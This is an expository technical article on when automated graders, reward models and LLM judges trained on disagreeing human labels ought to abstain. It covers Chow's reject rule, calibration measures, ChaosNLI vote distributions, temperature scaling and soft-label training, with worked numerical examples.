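# Calibrated abstention by automated evaluators trained on disagreeing human labels

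## How automated graders, disagreeing labels and abstention fit together

An automated grader is a system that rates or compares pieces of work in place of a person. The oldest kind in wide use scores student essays. E-rater, from Educational Testing Service, measures features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary and combines them into a score, using weights its developers fitted to human readers' scores. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same prompt, trained a model to predict the rankings, and used that model's scores to train the chatbot. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. For example, it might be given two summaries of one article and asked to pick the better one.

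People train automated graders on human ratings, check them against human ratings, or both, and human raters often disagree. A grader can abstain, meaning it gives an item no rating. Its operators then drop the item, re-examine it, or escalate it, which means handing it to a stronger judge or a person. Abstaining makes sense when the grader would probably be wrong. But when careful people rate an item differently, it isn't obvious what would make a rating wrong, so it isn't obvious when the grader should abstain.

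LLM judges still fall short of experts at comparing AI safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether nineteen models could pick which of two proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Both figures come from 92 of the easier pairs, on which one researcher felt strongly confident and saw a clear gap in quality. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is about chance level.

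### Why raters disagree

If 60% of a large pool of raters prefer summary A of an article and 40% prefer summary B, that split could have arisen in quite different ways.

Some of the votes for B may be mistakes by raters who skimmed the article, misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button, and who would have voted for A if they had been more careful. This kind of disagreement is label noise. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which sorts annotation problems by their source, recommends retraining the annotators, giving them feedback, or filtering out the careless ones.

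Raters may also disagree because the instructions left something open, such as whether a short summary is better than a complete one. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where an annotator can mark "Berlin" as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines say what to do when a city's name stands for a government. Sometimes the instructions are clear but the item lacks information. Whether a text containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the annotator may have no way to tell. Better instructions don't help in that case, because the annotator needs more context.

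Raters may also understand the text and instructions in the same way but weigh the merits differently, as when one cares more about accuracy and another about style. Retraining will not remove this difference unless it tells raters what to think. Differences between careful raters are called label variation, whether they come from ambiguity or from differing values.

The mix of error and genuine disagreement varies a good deal between datasets. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences between model outputs. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were attributed to pure error. Results from *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, are stronger evidence for rechecking labels. Annotators chose identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending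 on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that differed without contradicting one another, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid.

In the TASTE study by Baig and colleagues, pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, and a language model sorted 129 of these by main cause. The most common causes were different expectations about how an experiment would turn out (23%) and different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty (21%). In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text and doubts about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt together made up 11%. Questions about how an experiment will turn out, such as whether a technique will generalise,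 have right answers that a later experiment might reveal, but researchers cannot look them up while labelling.

### From many votes to one label

Most training and evaluation data carry one label per item, usually chosen by majority vote. Here the label becomes A, and the 40% of raters who preferred B are not recorded. Majority voting works well for correcting occasional slips. If each of three raters independently finds the right answer 80% of the time, their majority finds it 89.6% of the time. This assumes that a right answer exists and that the raters' slips are independent. Raters who share a misconception will outvote the one who doesn't.

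Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight votes by the reliability of the voters without an answer key. In their medical setting, several doctors take a patient's history and record different answers. The model has one true category for each item, a prevalence for each category, and for each rater a table of how often that rater reports category $k'$ when the truth is $k$. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true categories, estimates every rater's error rates, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each category for each item, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example with three raters who vote 1, 1 and 2. Category 2 is four times as common as category 1, and the two raters who voted 1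 often do so by mistake, so the model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. The model assumes that every item has a true category. If the two summaries get 100 votes, 60 for A and 40 for B, from raters who are each right 70% of the time, and the model starts with no lean to either side, it puts the odds that A is "truly" better above twenty million to one and counts the 40 votes for B as mistakes.

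Near-certainty is correct if the disagreeing labels were lapses, but if they came from readers who care about different things, it comes only from the assumption that they were lapses. The vote distribution, the share of a defined pool of readers that would give each label, keeps the information that both methods discard.

### When to abstain: Chow's rule

An abstaining grader needs two parts besides the rating itself. One is a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the rating is to be right. The other is a threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, write the combination for an LLM judge $f$ with confidence $c_{LM}$ and threshold $\lambda$ as

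$$
(f, c_{LM})(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c_{LM}(x) \ge \lambda \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no rating. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction, and two numbers describe how it performs. Coverage is the share of items that the grader rates. Selective risk is the error rate among those items only. A grader that rates 800 items out of 1,000 and gets 80 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. Raise the threshold and it might rate 500 with 25 wrong, for 50% and 5%. Either number means little alone, since a grader can reach a very low selective risk by rating almost nothing. With human-labelled items held back as a calibration set, operators can choose the threshold by trial, or by a statistical test that guarantees a limit on selective risk.

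Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what errors and reviews cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for pattern-recognition systems, and the derivation is short. Let a correct rating cost nothing, a wrong rating cost 1 and a review cost $c$, and suppose for now that a review always returns the right label. Write $e(x)$ for the probability that the grader's rating of item $x$ is wrong. Then

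$$
\text{expected cost of rating } x = e(x)\cdot 1 + (1-e(x))\cdot 0 = e(x), \qquad \text{cost of abstaining} = c .
$$

So the grader should abstain when $e(x) > c$. The total cost is a sum over items, and the choice on one item does not affect the others, so choosing the lower-cost option for each item minimizes the total. Equivalently, the grader should abstain when its confidence, $1 - e(x)$, is below $1 - c$. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, $c = 0.2$ and the grader should rate only items where its confidence is at least 0.8. With two possible labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so there is no reason to abstain if a review costs at least half as much as an error.

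Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate. If an operator lowers $c$ slightly, the items newly sent to review are those whose error probability was almost exactly $c$. Near $c = 0.2$, sending another 5% of items to review therefore removes errors on about 1% of all items. Adding up such steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without any labelled items.

The optimality of Chow's rule depends on exact probabilities, which no real grader has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class instead. Suppose a grader reports a confidence of 0.9 on a group of items but is right on only 70% of them. At $c = 0.2$, under the rule, the grader rates them all, with an average loss of 0.3 per item, compared with 0.2 if they had been sent for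 review.

### Calibration and ranking

That last grader is poorly calibrated. A grader is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of its ratings with confidence 0.9 should be correct. This definition depends on a standard of correctness, which is usually the majority label. Jung and colleagues, for instance, take the majority as "the" human preference wherever several people labelled an item.

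The common summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $n$ ratings into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. In each bin $B_m$, compare the share of correct ratings with the average confidence, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$
\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| .
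$$

Suppose an automated grader gives 100 ratings. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect, is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

For abstention to be useful, wrong ratings must also tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct rating has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that some confidence threshold separates every error from every correct rating, and 0.5 means that the confidences rank them no better than random numbers would.

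A grader can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A grader that is right on 70% of items and always reports a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, because any threshold either keeps everything or rejects everything. Another grader, also right 70% of the time, might report 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE, with bins a tenth wide, is about 0.28. Chow's threshold of 0.8 would accept all its errors, while a threshold of 0.97 would reject them all. An operator with a calibration set could find that threshold, or could rescale the confidences to match the observed accuracy. Rescaling can't help the first grader, because every item would still have the same confidence.

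Real judges show the same separation between calibration and the ability to pick out errors. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, since superseded, compare summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They measured its confidence in two ways: the probability it assigned to its chosen label, and the number it gave when asked how sure it was. The two were almost equally badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.196 and 0.194, but the label probability was of some use for picking out errors (AUROC 0.731), while the stated number was barely better than chance (0.548). The much weaker Mistral-7B, with its confidence averaged over several simulated annotators, had a better ECE than either (0.103), so someone choosing a judge by calibration error alone would have picked it. Yet it ranked its errors less well (AUROC 0.654) than GPT-4-turbo's label probability did.

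### The same grader against two targets

Suppose the grader estimates that 60% of the pool prefers summary A in the earlier example of two summaries, and that this estimate is exact. The grader rates A the better summary, and its chance of being wrong depends on whose label counts as correct.

The grader errs 40% of the time if the target is the label of one rater drawn at random from the pool, but never if the target is the majority label. Under Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$, it should abstain in the random-rater case, because 0.4 is more than 0.2, and rate in the majority case, because 0 is less. The grader and $c$ are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the target, which should follow from what the rating is for. A publisher who wants the summary that more readers will like needs the majority label. A service that picks a summary for one unknown reader needs the random-rater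 target, because it will disappoint that reader 40% of the time. The target also affects calibration, since a confidence of 0.6 is exactly right as a forecast of the next rater's label but much too low as a forecast of the majority label. Measures based on the whole vote distribution can avoid this mismatch.

Some errors can also be treated as worse than others. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) regard either label as defensible when annotators split 6–4 over whether a comment is toxic, but they regard an error on a 10–0 vote as a clear failure. They set the penalty for an error to the absolute value of $\log\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}$, which is about seven times as large for the 10–0 vote as for the 6–4 vote. On a large set of online comments, a simple word-frequency classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but incurred only 1.8%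 of the total possible penalty, because most of its errors were on comments that had split the annotators. Chow's rule can take this into account by multiplying $e(x)$ by the penalty for an error on that item. If the penalty is 1 for an error on a unanimous vote and a seventh of that for one on a 6–4 vote, a 40% chance of choosing the minority label on the 6–4 vote gives an expected penalty of about 0.06, so a review costing 0.2 is not worthwhile.

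So far the grader has known the split. In practice it has to estimate it, which adds a second kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the next rating that comes from real disagreement in the pool is aleatoric, and it stays however many labels anyone collects. The grader's own ignorance of the vote distribution is epistemic, and more labels reduce it. Suppose the only evidence about the summaries is a sample of votes from the pool, and every possible split was equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

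| Votes for A and B | Chance that the next rater prefers B | Chance that most of the pool prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 43% | 34% |
| 12 and 8 | 41% | 19% |
| 60 and 40 | 40% | 2% |

The middle column hardly changes. The right-hand column falls from 34% to 2%, crossing Chow's threshold for $c = 0.2$ at around twenty votes. A grader predicting the majority label should therefore abstain with five votes and rate with a hundred. A grader predicting a random rater's label should abstain throughout, and collecting more votes would waste money.

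There is good evidence that disagreement can persist in this way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whose work is reviewed in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), found that disagreement remained as they collected more ratings for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the claim that disagreement stays however many labels anyone collects assumes a fixed pool of raters, fixed instructions and fixed information. Rewriting the guideline on Berlin should remove much of the disagreement over it, and telling the grader who is rating makes some of the seemingly random disagreement predictable. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the apparent source of disagreement depended on how an error was defined. When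 an error meant a departure from a shared consensus label, ambiguous items explained much of the disagreement. When it meant a departure from the annotator's own considered answer, much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators, which more data is unlikely to resolve, according to the paper.

### What a human review returns

Chow's derivation supposed that a review always returns the right label. On a 60/40 item it doesn't. One reviewer drawn from the pool returns the majority view 60% of the time. Three reviewers who vote return it with probability

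$$
0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648 ,
$$

so tripling the cost of the review buys 4.8 percentage points. Reaching 95% would take about 65 reviewers. Meanwhile a grader that knows the split returns the majority view every time.

The grader also does better than a reviewer when the target is a random rater's label, unless the reviewer is that rater. A reviewer's label matches another random rater's with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while the grader matches it 60% of the time by always answering A. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the review misses the target, abstaining has an expected loss of $c + r(x)$, and the grader should abstain only when $e(x) > c + r(x)$. With $c = 0.2$, the expected loss is 0 for answering and 0.6 for abstaining when the target is the majority label, and 0.4 and 0.68 when it is another random rater's label, so abstaining in favour of one ordinary reviewer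 isn't worthwhile in either case.

If the 40% were lapses, the calculation would be different. A reviewer with enough time to read both summaries properly would return A almost every time, $r(x)$ would be close to zero, and the simple form of Chow's rule would be nearly right again. If a grader reports only "60% for A", its operator cannot tell which of these situations applies.

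## Why a perfect model of human votes looks badly calibrated on ChaosNLI

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to check whether a grader's "60%" matches the split among raters, but ChaosNLI has a hundred. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the dataset, which mainly covers natural language inference. In this task, a rater reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The dataset has 1,514 sentence pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two older datasets, and only three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label for each pair. A third part has 1,532 items from a related task and also includes easy items.

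In one pair, an elderly woman makes a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of the hundred raters, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction. In another, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters chose entailment, but 93 of the hundred new ones chose neutral. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, so the majority vote of five raters is a poor guide to a larger group's judgment on borderline items.

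Careless raters would have distorted the vote shares, and majority voting could not have corrected this, so Nie and colleagues tested their raters on items with near-unanimous answers. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and later checks removed 14%. The accuracy of those who stayed levelled off at about 92% on these items, and an error rate that low can't produce a split of 35, 31 and 34. A separate group of a hundred raters then labelled a sample of 200 items from each part. Their vote shares were far closer to the first group's than any of nine language models' predictions were. Researchers still use the dataset; *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared seven open reasoning models with its votes.

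### The oracle and three new measures

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, imagined a model that outputs the exact vote shares for every item, and called it the oracle. It picks the label with the largest share, which is the majority label by definition, so it is always right. Its confidence is that label's share, which is below 1 wherever anyone disagreed. Three items show what happens to the expected calibration error (ECE):

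| Votes for the three labels | Oracle's confidence | Accuracy against the majority label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With each item in its own bin, the ECE is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3. Any other binning gives the same result, because accuracy is 1 in every bin and the ECE is therefore 1 minus the average confidence. The oracle would have to report full confidence on all three items to get an ECE of zero, even on the item where half the raters chose another label. Yet 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are exactly the probabilities that a randomly chosen rater gave the oracle's label.

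This penalty also affects real models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared two versions of a small language model on ChaosNLI. The version trained on vote shares was closer to the human votes on every measure that used them, but its ECE was 0.098, compared with 0.036 for the version trained on majority labels.

Baan and colleagues proposed three measures to replace ECE on such tasks. Each compares the model's probabilities $f(x)$ with the observed vote shares $\bar\pi(x)$. The entropy error is

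$$
\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\bar\pi(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .
$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has an equal share. A negative error means that the model's probabilities are less spread out than the raters' votes. The measure ignores which label is which, so a model that gives entailment 60% and contradiction 40% has zero error even when 40% of raters chose entailment and 60% chose contradiction.

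The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the raters:

$$
\mathrm{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[\operatorname{argsort} f(x_n) = \operatorname{argsort} \bar\pi(x_n)\bigr],
$$

where the bracket is 1 if the orders match and 0 otherwise. It catches swapped labels but ignores the size of the shares.

The strictest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

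$$
\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)\bigr| .
$$

If the model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the raters' shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the distance is (0.40 + 0.23 + 0.17)/2 = 0.40. The distance is zero only when the model's probability for every label equals the share of raters who chose it.

### What temperature scaling did to RoBERTa

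The case study in the 2022 paper used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Its results were:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

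The oracle had the worst ECE of the three, and the scaled RoBERTa's was nearly perfect. But scaling brought RoBERTa only slightly closer to the human votes.

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) proposed, is a correction that developers apply after training. A classifier computes a raw score $z_c$ for each label, and the correction divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

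$$
f_c(x) = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)} .
$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the labels, so accuracy and the ranking score stay the same. Baan and colleagues used $T = 2.0$, the value that gave the lowest ECE on the test items. Choosing the temperature on the test items is unrealistically favourable, but they did it to see the most that the method could achieve.

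Dividing the scores by 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This turns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 into 0.684, 0.191 and 0.125. Suppose the model gave those probabilities, before scaling, on two items. On the first, the raters split 50, 30 and 20, and scaling cuts the distance from 0.40 to 0.18. On the second, they split 90, 7 and 3, which the model had matched exactly, and scaling raises the distance from 0 to 0.22. The average distance stays at 0.20. RoBERTa's errors changed similarly, with fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Its average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so it went from too certain to less certain than the raters.

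The low ECE after scaling means that RoBERTa's average confidence was within 0.03 of its accuracy of 0.74. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, so the average share of raters who chose the majority label was about 0.75. These averages are nearly equal, but RoBERTa's confidence reflects how often it missed the majority label, while the raters' share reflects how often they disagreed with that label. A model's average confidence can therefore match the raters' average share even if its confidence on individual items doesn't reflect how much people disagree about them.

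Some of the miscalibration comes from tuning the temperature to majority labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tuned the temperature of a larger RoBERTa to either majority labels or vote shares on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. ECE, measured against randomly drawn votes, was 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with vote shares. Tuning to one random vote per item worked just as well (2.8%), because the errors in single votes average out over a large calibration set when only one temperature is estimated. The majority vote errs in the same direction on every item, so adding items doesn't help.

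Even with the right target, scaling by a single temperature can't identify which items are contested. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy was 0.487 before temperature scaling to majority labels and 0.491 after.

### How many votes the measures need

Judging predictions on individual items takes many more votes than tuning a temperature, because the observed shares are only a sample. If 60% of a large pool would choose one label and 40% the other, a model that predicts exactly those shares has an expected total variation distance of 0.17 against five votes, 0.09 against 20, and 0.04 against 100. Even the distance at 100 votes is as large as RoBERTa's whole improvement. With a single vote, a falsely certain model scores better, since predicting 100% gives an expected distance of 0.40 and predicting 60% gives 0.48. Giving the true probabilities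 is close to the best strategy only when there are many votes, although Baan and colleagues call the distance a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which the true probabilities score best.

Entropy needs a similar number of votes. Three votes on the same item are unanimous 28% of the time, which makes the measured entropy zero. Kohli found that entropy from three votes correlated at 0.44 with entropy from all hundred, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) found that twenty raters gave a good estimate of the shares among a thousand. About twenty votes per item is therefore a reasonable minimum for the entropy error and the total variation distance, though more would be better for comparing similar models.

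The ranking score has no such minimum, because when labels are nearly tied, even a hundred votes may not settle their order. When Nie and colleagues collected labels from a second group of a hundred raters, the majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the sampled SNLI items and only 86% of the MNLI items.

### Two questions a grader can answer

The oracle argument assumes that a model which predicts the vote shares exactly is perfectly calibrated, which is true if confidence means the share of raters who would agree. But for the publisher who needs the majority label, the oracle's 0.5 on the item that split 50, 30 and 20 is too low, so a high ECE against majority labels is correct. The same ECE would be misleading for a user who wants to know how divided people are.

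A grader can report both the share of raters it predicts will choose a label and the probability that this label is the majority choice. Neither determines the other. Suppose there are two labels, and one grader assigns 100% probability to a 60% share of raters choosing entailment. Another assigns equal probability to shares of 90% and 30%. The expected share is 60% for both, but the probability that entailment is the majority label is 100% for the first grader and 50% for the second. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that users need both kinds of information and that one set of probabilities can't carry both. It proposes using the model's probabilities to represent the raters' views, and suggests that a separate module could be trained to predict the model's errors. Developers could then check the probabilities with total variation distance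 and the error predictions with ECE.

The number of raters behind each majority label also matters. If 60% of a pool would choose a label, a majority of five chooses it only 68% of the time, so a grader that knows the split should report 0.68 if the calibration labels come from five-person votes. Panel size can also distort comparisons between LLM judges and people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that scoring an LLM judge against a pooled human rating, but each person against other individuals' noisier ratings, gives the judge an easier target.

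### Whether matching the votes makes for good decisions

Kang and Mussmann, who proposed the penalties based on vote margins, object that a model can match the vote distribution more closely and still make worse decisions. Suppose 55% of raters call a comment toxic and a model predicts 45%. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model chooses the minority label. If 90% call a comment toxic and the model predicts 60%, the distance is 0.30 but the label is right. With a hundred votes on each comment, their penalty for mislabeling the first is about a tenth of what it would be for mislabeling the second.

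The two approaches often agree in practice. Across Kang and Mussmann's datasets, penalty-weighted error ranked methods much like the Brier score, which measures squared error in the predicted probabilities, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The penalties also depend on the choice of formula, and one based on entropy roughly halves the weighted error on the online comments. More seriously, using the penalties means assuming that a mistake matters little when the vote is split. Kang and Mussmann warn that raters may split on some items because those items affect marginalised groups with few members among the raters.

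A grader that can abstain has to decide correctly when to abstain, as well as choose the right label. Suppose the target is a random rater's label and Chow's threshold is 0.8. The grader should then rate the comment that 90% of raters call toxic. A model that predicts 60% will abstain, although its label is right. A prediction of 82% or 99% would lead to the correct decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold the true probability is on. Total variation distance counts every error in the shares, including the many that would never change a decision.

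### Where to put the threshold

At the same threshold of 0.8, the oracle should rate only the first of the three items in the earlier table if it predicts a random rater's label, but all three if it predicts the majority label.

An operator who wants agreement with the majority should therefore apply the threshold to the estimated chance that the majority will agree, and can calibrate that estimate on majority labels. An operator who wants to predict individual raters should use the estimated vote share and calibrate it on randomly drawn votes, because calibrating on majority labels would make the grader overconfident about individual raters. In a small artificial example, Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling to majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against random raters' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

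Some operators may want to abstain on divided items even when the majority label is clear. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) recommends this for subjective tasks, on the grounds that items with more agreement have clearer correct answers. These operators should set the threshold on the vote share or its entropy, at a level that reflects how much disagreement they will accept. They can't determine that level from majority labels. Deciding when to escalate requires both estimates, as in a later experiment on ChaosNLI, because a stronger judge may help when the grader's prediction of the human vote is uncertain but can't remove a 50–50 split that the grader has already predicted correctly.

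## Training a grader on vote shares instead of majority labels

Developers can train a grader to predict how raters will split by using the split itself as the training target, for example 60% for summary A and 40% for summary B. Researchers call this a soft label. The majority label for the same item is a hard label, equivalent to a target of 100% for A.

### The loss and its minimum

During training, a classifier's parameters change in small steps that reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from the target. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an item $x$ with vote shares $\bar\pi(x)$ and model probabilities $f(x)$, it is

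$$
L(x) = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c(x)\,\log f_c(x) .
$$

If the model gives summary A a probability $q$, the loss on the 60/40 item is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$. Its slope, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.6$, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true split. The same holds for any number of labels, because the loss has two parts:

$$
L(x) = H(\bar\pi(x)) + \sum_c \bar\pi_c(x)\,\log\frac{\bar\pi_c(x)}{f_c(x)} .
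$$

The first part is the entropy of the votes, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares and positive otherwise. A model that assigns A a probability of 99% on this item has a KL divergence of 1.18.

With the majority label as the target, the loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for that label, so the loss keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. Each training step changes a label's raw score in proportion to the target minus the model's probability. If 60% of the votes are for A and the model already gives A 60%, training on the vote shares leaves A's score unchanged, but training on the majority label still raises it.

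Developers can also skip the shares and treat each rater's label as a separate training example. If $m$ raters gave the labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$, then

$$
\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log f_{y_j}(x) = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c(x)\,\log f_c(x),
$$

because the term $-\log f_c(x)$ appears once for every rater who chose label $c$. The loss is the same as before, so its minimum is too. The one practical difference is that items with more raters count for more, unless developers average the loss within each item.

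A grader has to treat similar items alike, so what it learns about one item depends on the labels of others like it. Suppose the training data contain many similar items, each labeled by five raters from a pool in which 60% would choose A. The majority label will be A on 68% of these items, so a grader trained on majority labels should learn to give A a probability of 68%. With a hundred raters per item, that probability would be about 97%. Larger panels therefore make the majority labels more reliable but push the grader's probability further from 60%.

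### Better labels or softer ones

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two targets on three datasets. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen text or image models and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Lower KL divergence is better:

| Dataset | Labels per item | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
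|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN (politeness of texts) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H (harder images) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on every dataset, reducing KL divergence by 13%, 16% and 32%, without lowering accuracy. The abstract gives the average reduction as 32%, but these three figures average about 20%. On ChaosNLI, soft labels also raised the correlation between the classifier's entropy and the raters' entropy from 0.13 to 0.28, so the classifier became better at recognising which items divide people but was still poor at it.

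Singh and colleagues took both targets from the same votes. Some earlier studies instead compared a dataset's original labels with newly collected vote shares, and new votes also correct wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to label images of handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial digits that a neural network had made by blending two others. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows the gain in accuracy from each change, in percentage points, as a range across the three networks:

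| Test images | Original to new majority labels | New majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raters unanimous | −0.9 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| MNIST, raters disagreed | −0.4 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Blended digits, raters unanimous | 9.0 to 14.8 | 4.0 to 7.1 |
| Blended digits, raters disagreed | 0.7 to 4.4 | 4.4 to 6.3 |

Correcting the labels produced most of the gain on blended digits that raters agreed about, while soft labels produced at least half of it on those they disagreed about. Soft labels had a larger effect on the predicted shares. For the strongest of the three networks, they cut the KL divergence from 0.91 to 0.48 on the disputed blended digits and left it almost unchanged on the unanimous ones.

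Each image had about six annotations, so the gains don't require a hundred votes. But raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so six annotations carry more information than six ordinary votes. The study's networks are also tiny, and blurred digits are ambiguous in a simpler way than essays or chatbot answers.

Soft labels can do slightly worse than majority labels when there are few votes and many possible labels. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained classifiers on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 possible emotions and three to five raters per comment. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence and runs from 0 to 1. Three standard methods scored between 0.516 and 0.524 with majority labels and between 0.528 and 0.538 with soft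 labels. The soft-label predictions were too spread out, and sharpening them with a temperature of about 0.7 lowered the divergence to between 0.47 and 0.48.

The measure may explain part of this result. With five votes, at least 23 of the 28 emotions receive none, even if a larger pool would give several of them a small share. The observed votes therefore look more concentrated than the pool's opinion, so the measure, like total variation distance, favours predictions that are too certain.

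### Predicting one rater at a time

A grader can also predict each rater's label and then count the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which this approach did well. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. One task was to predict the vote shares for each item, and the other was to predict each rater's label.

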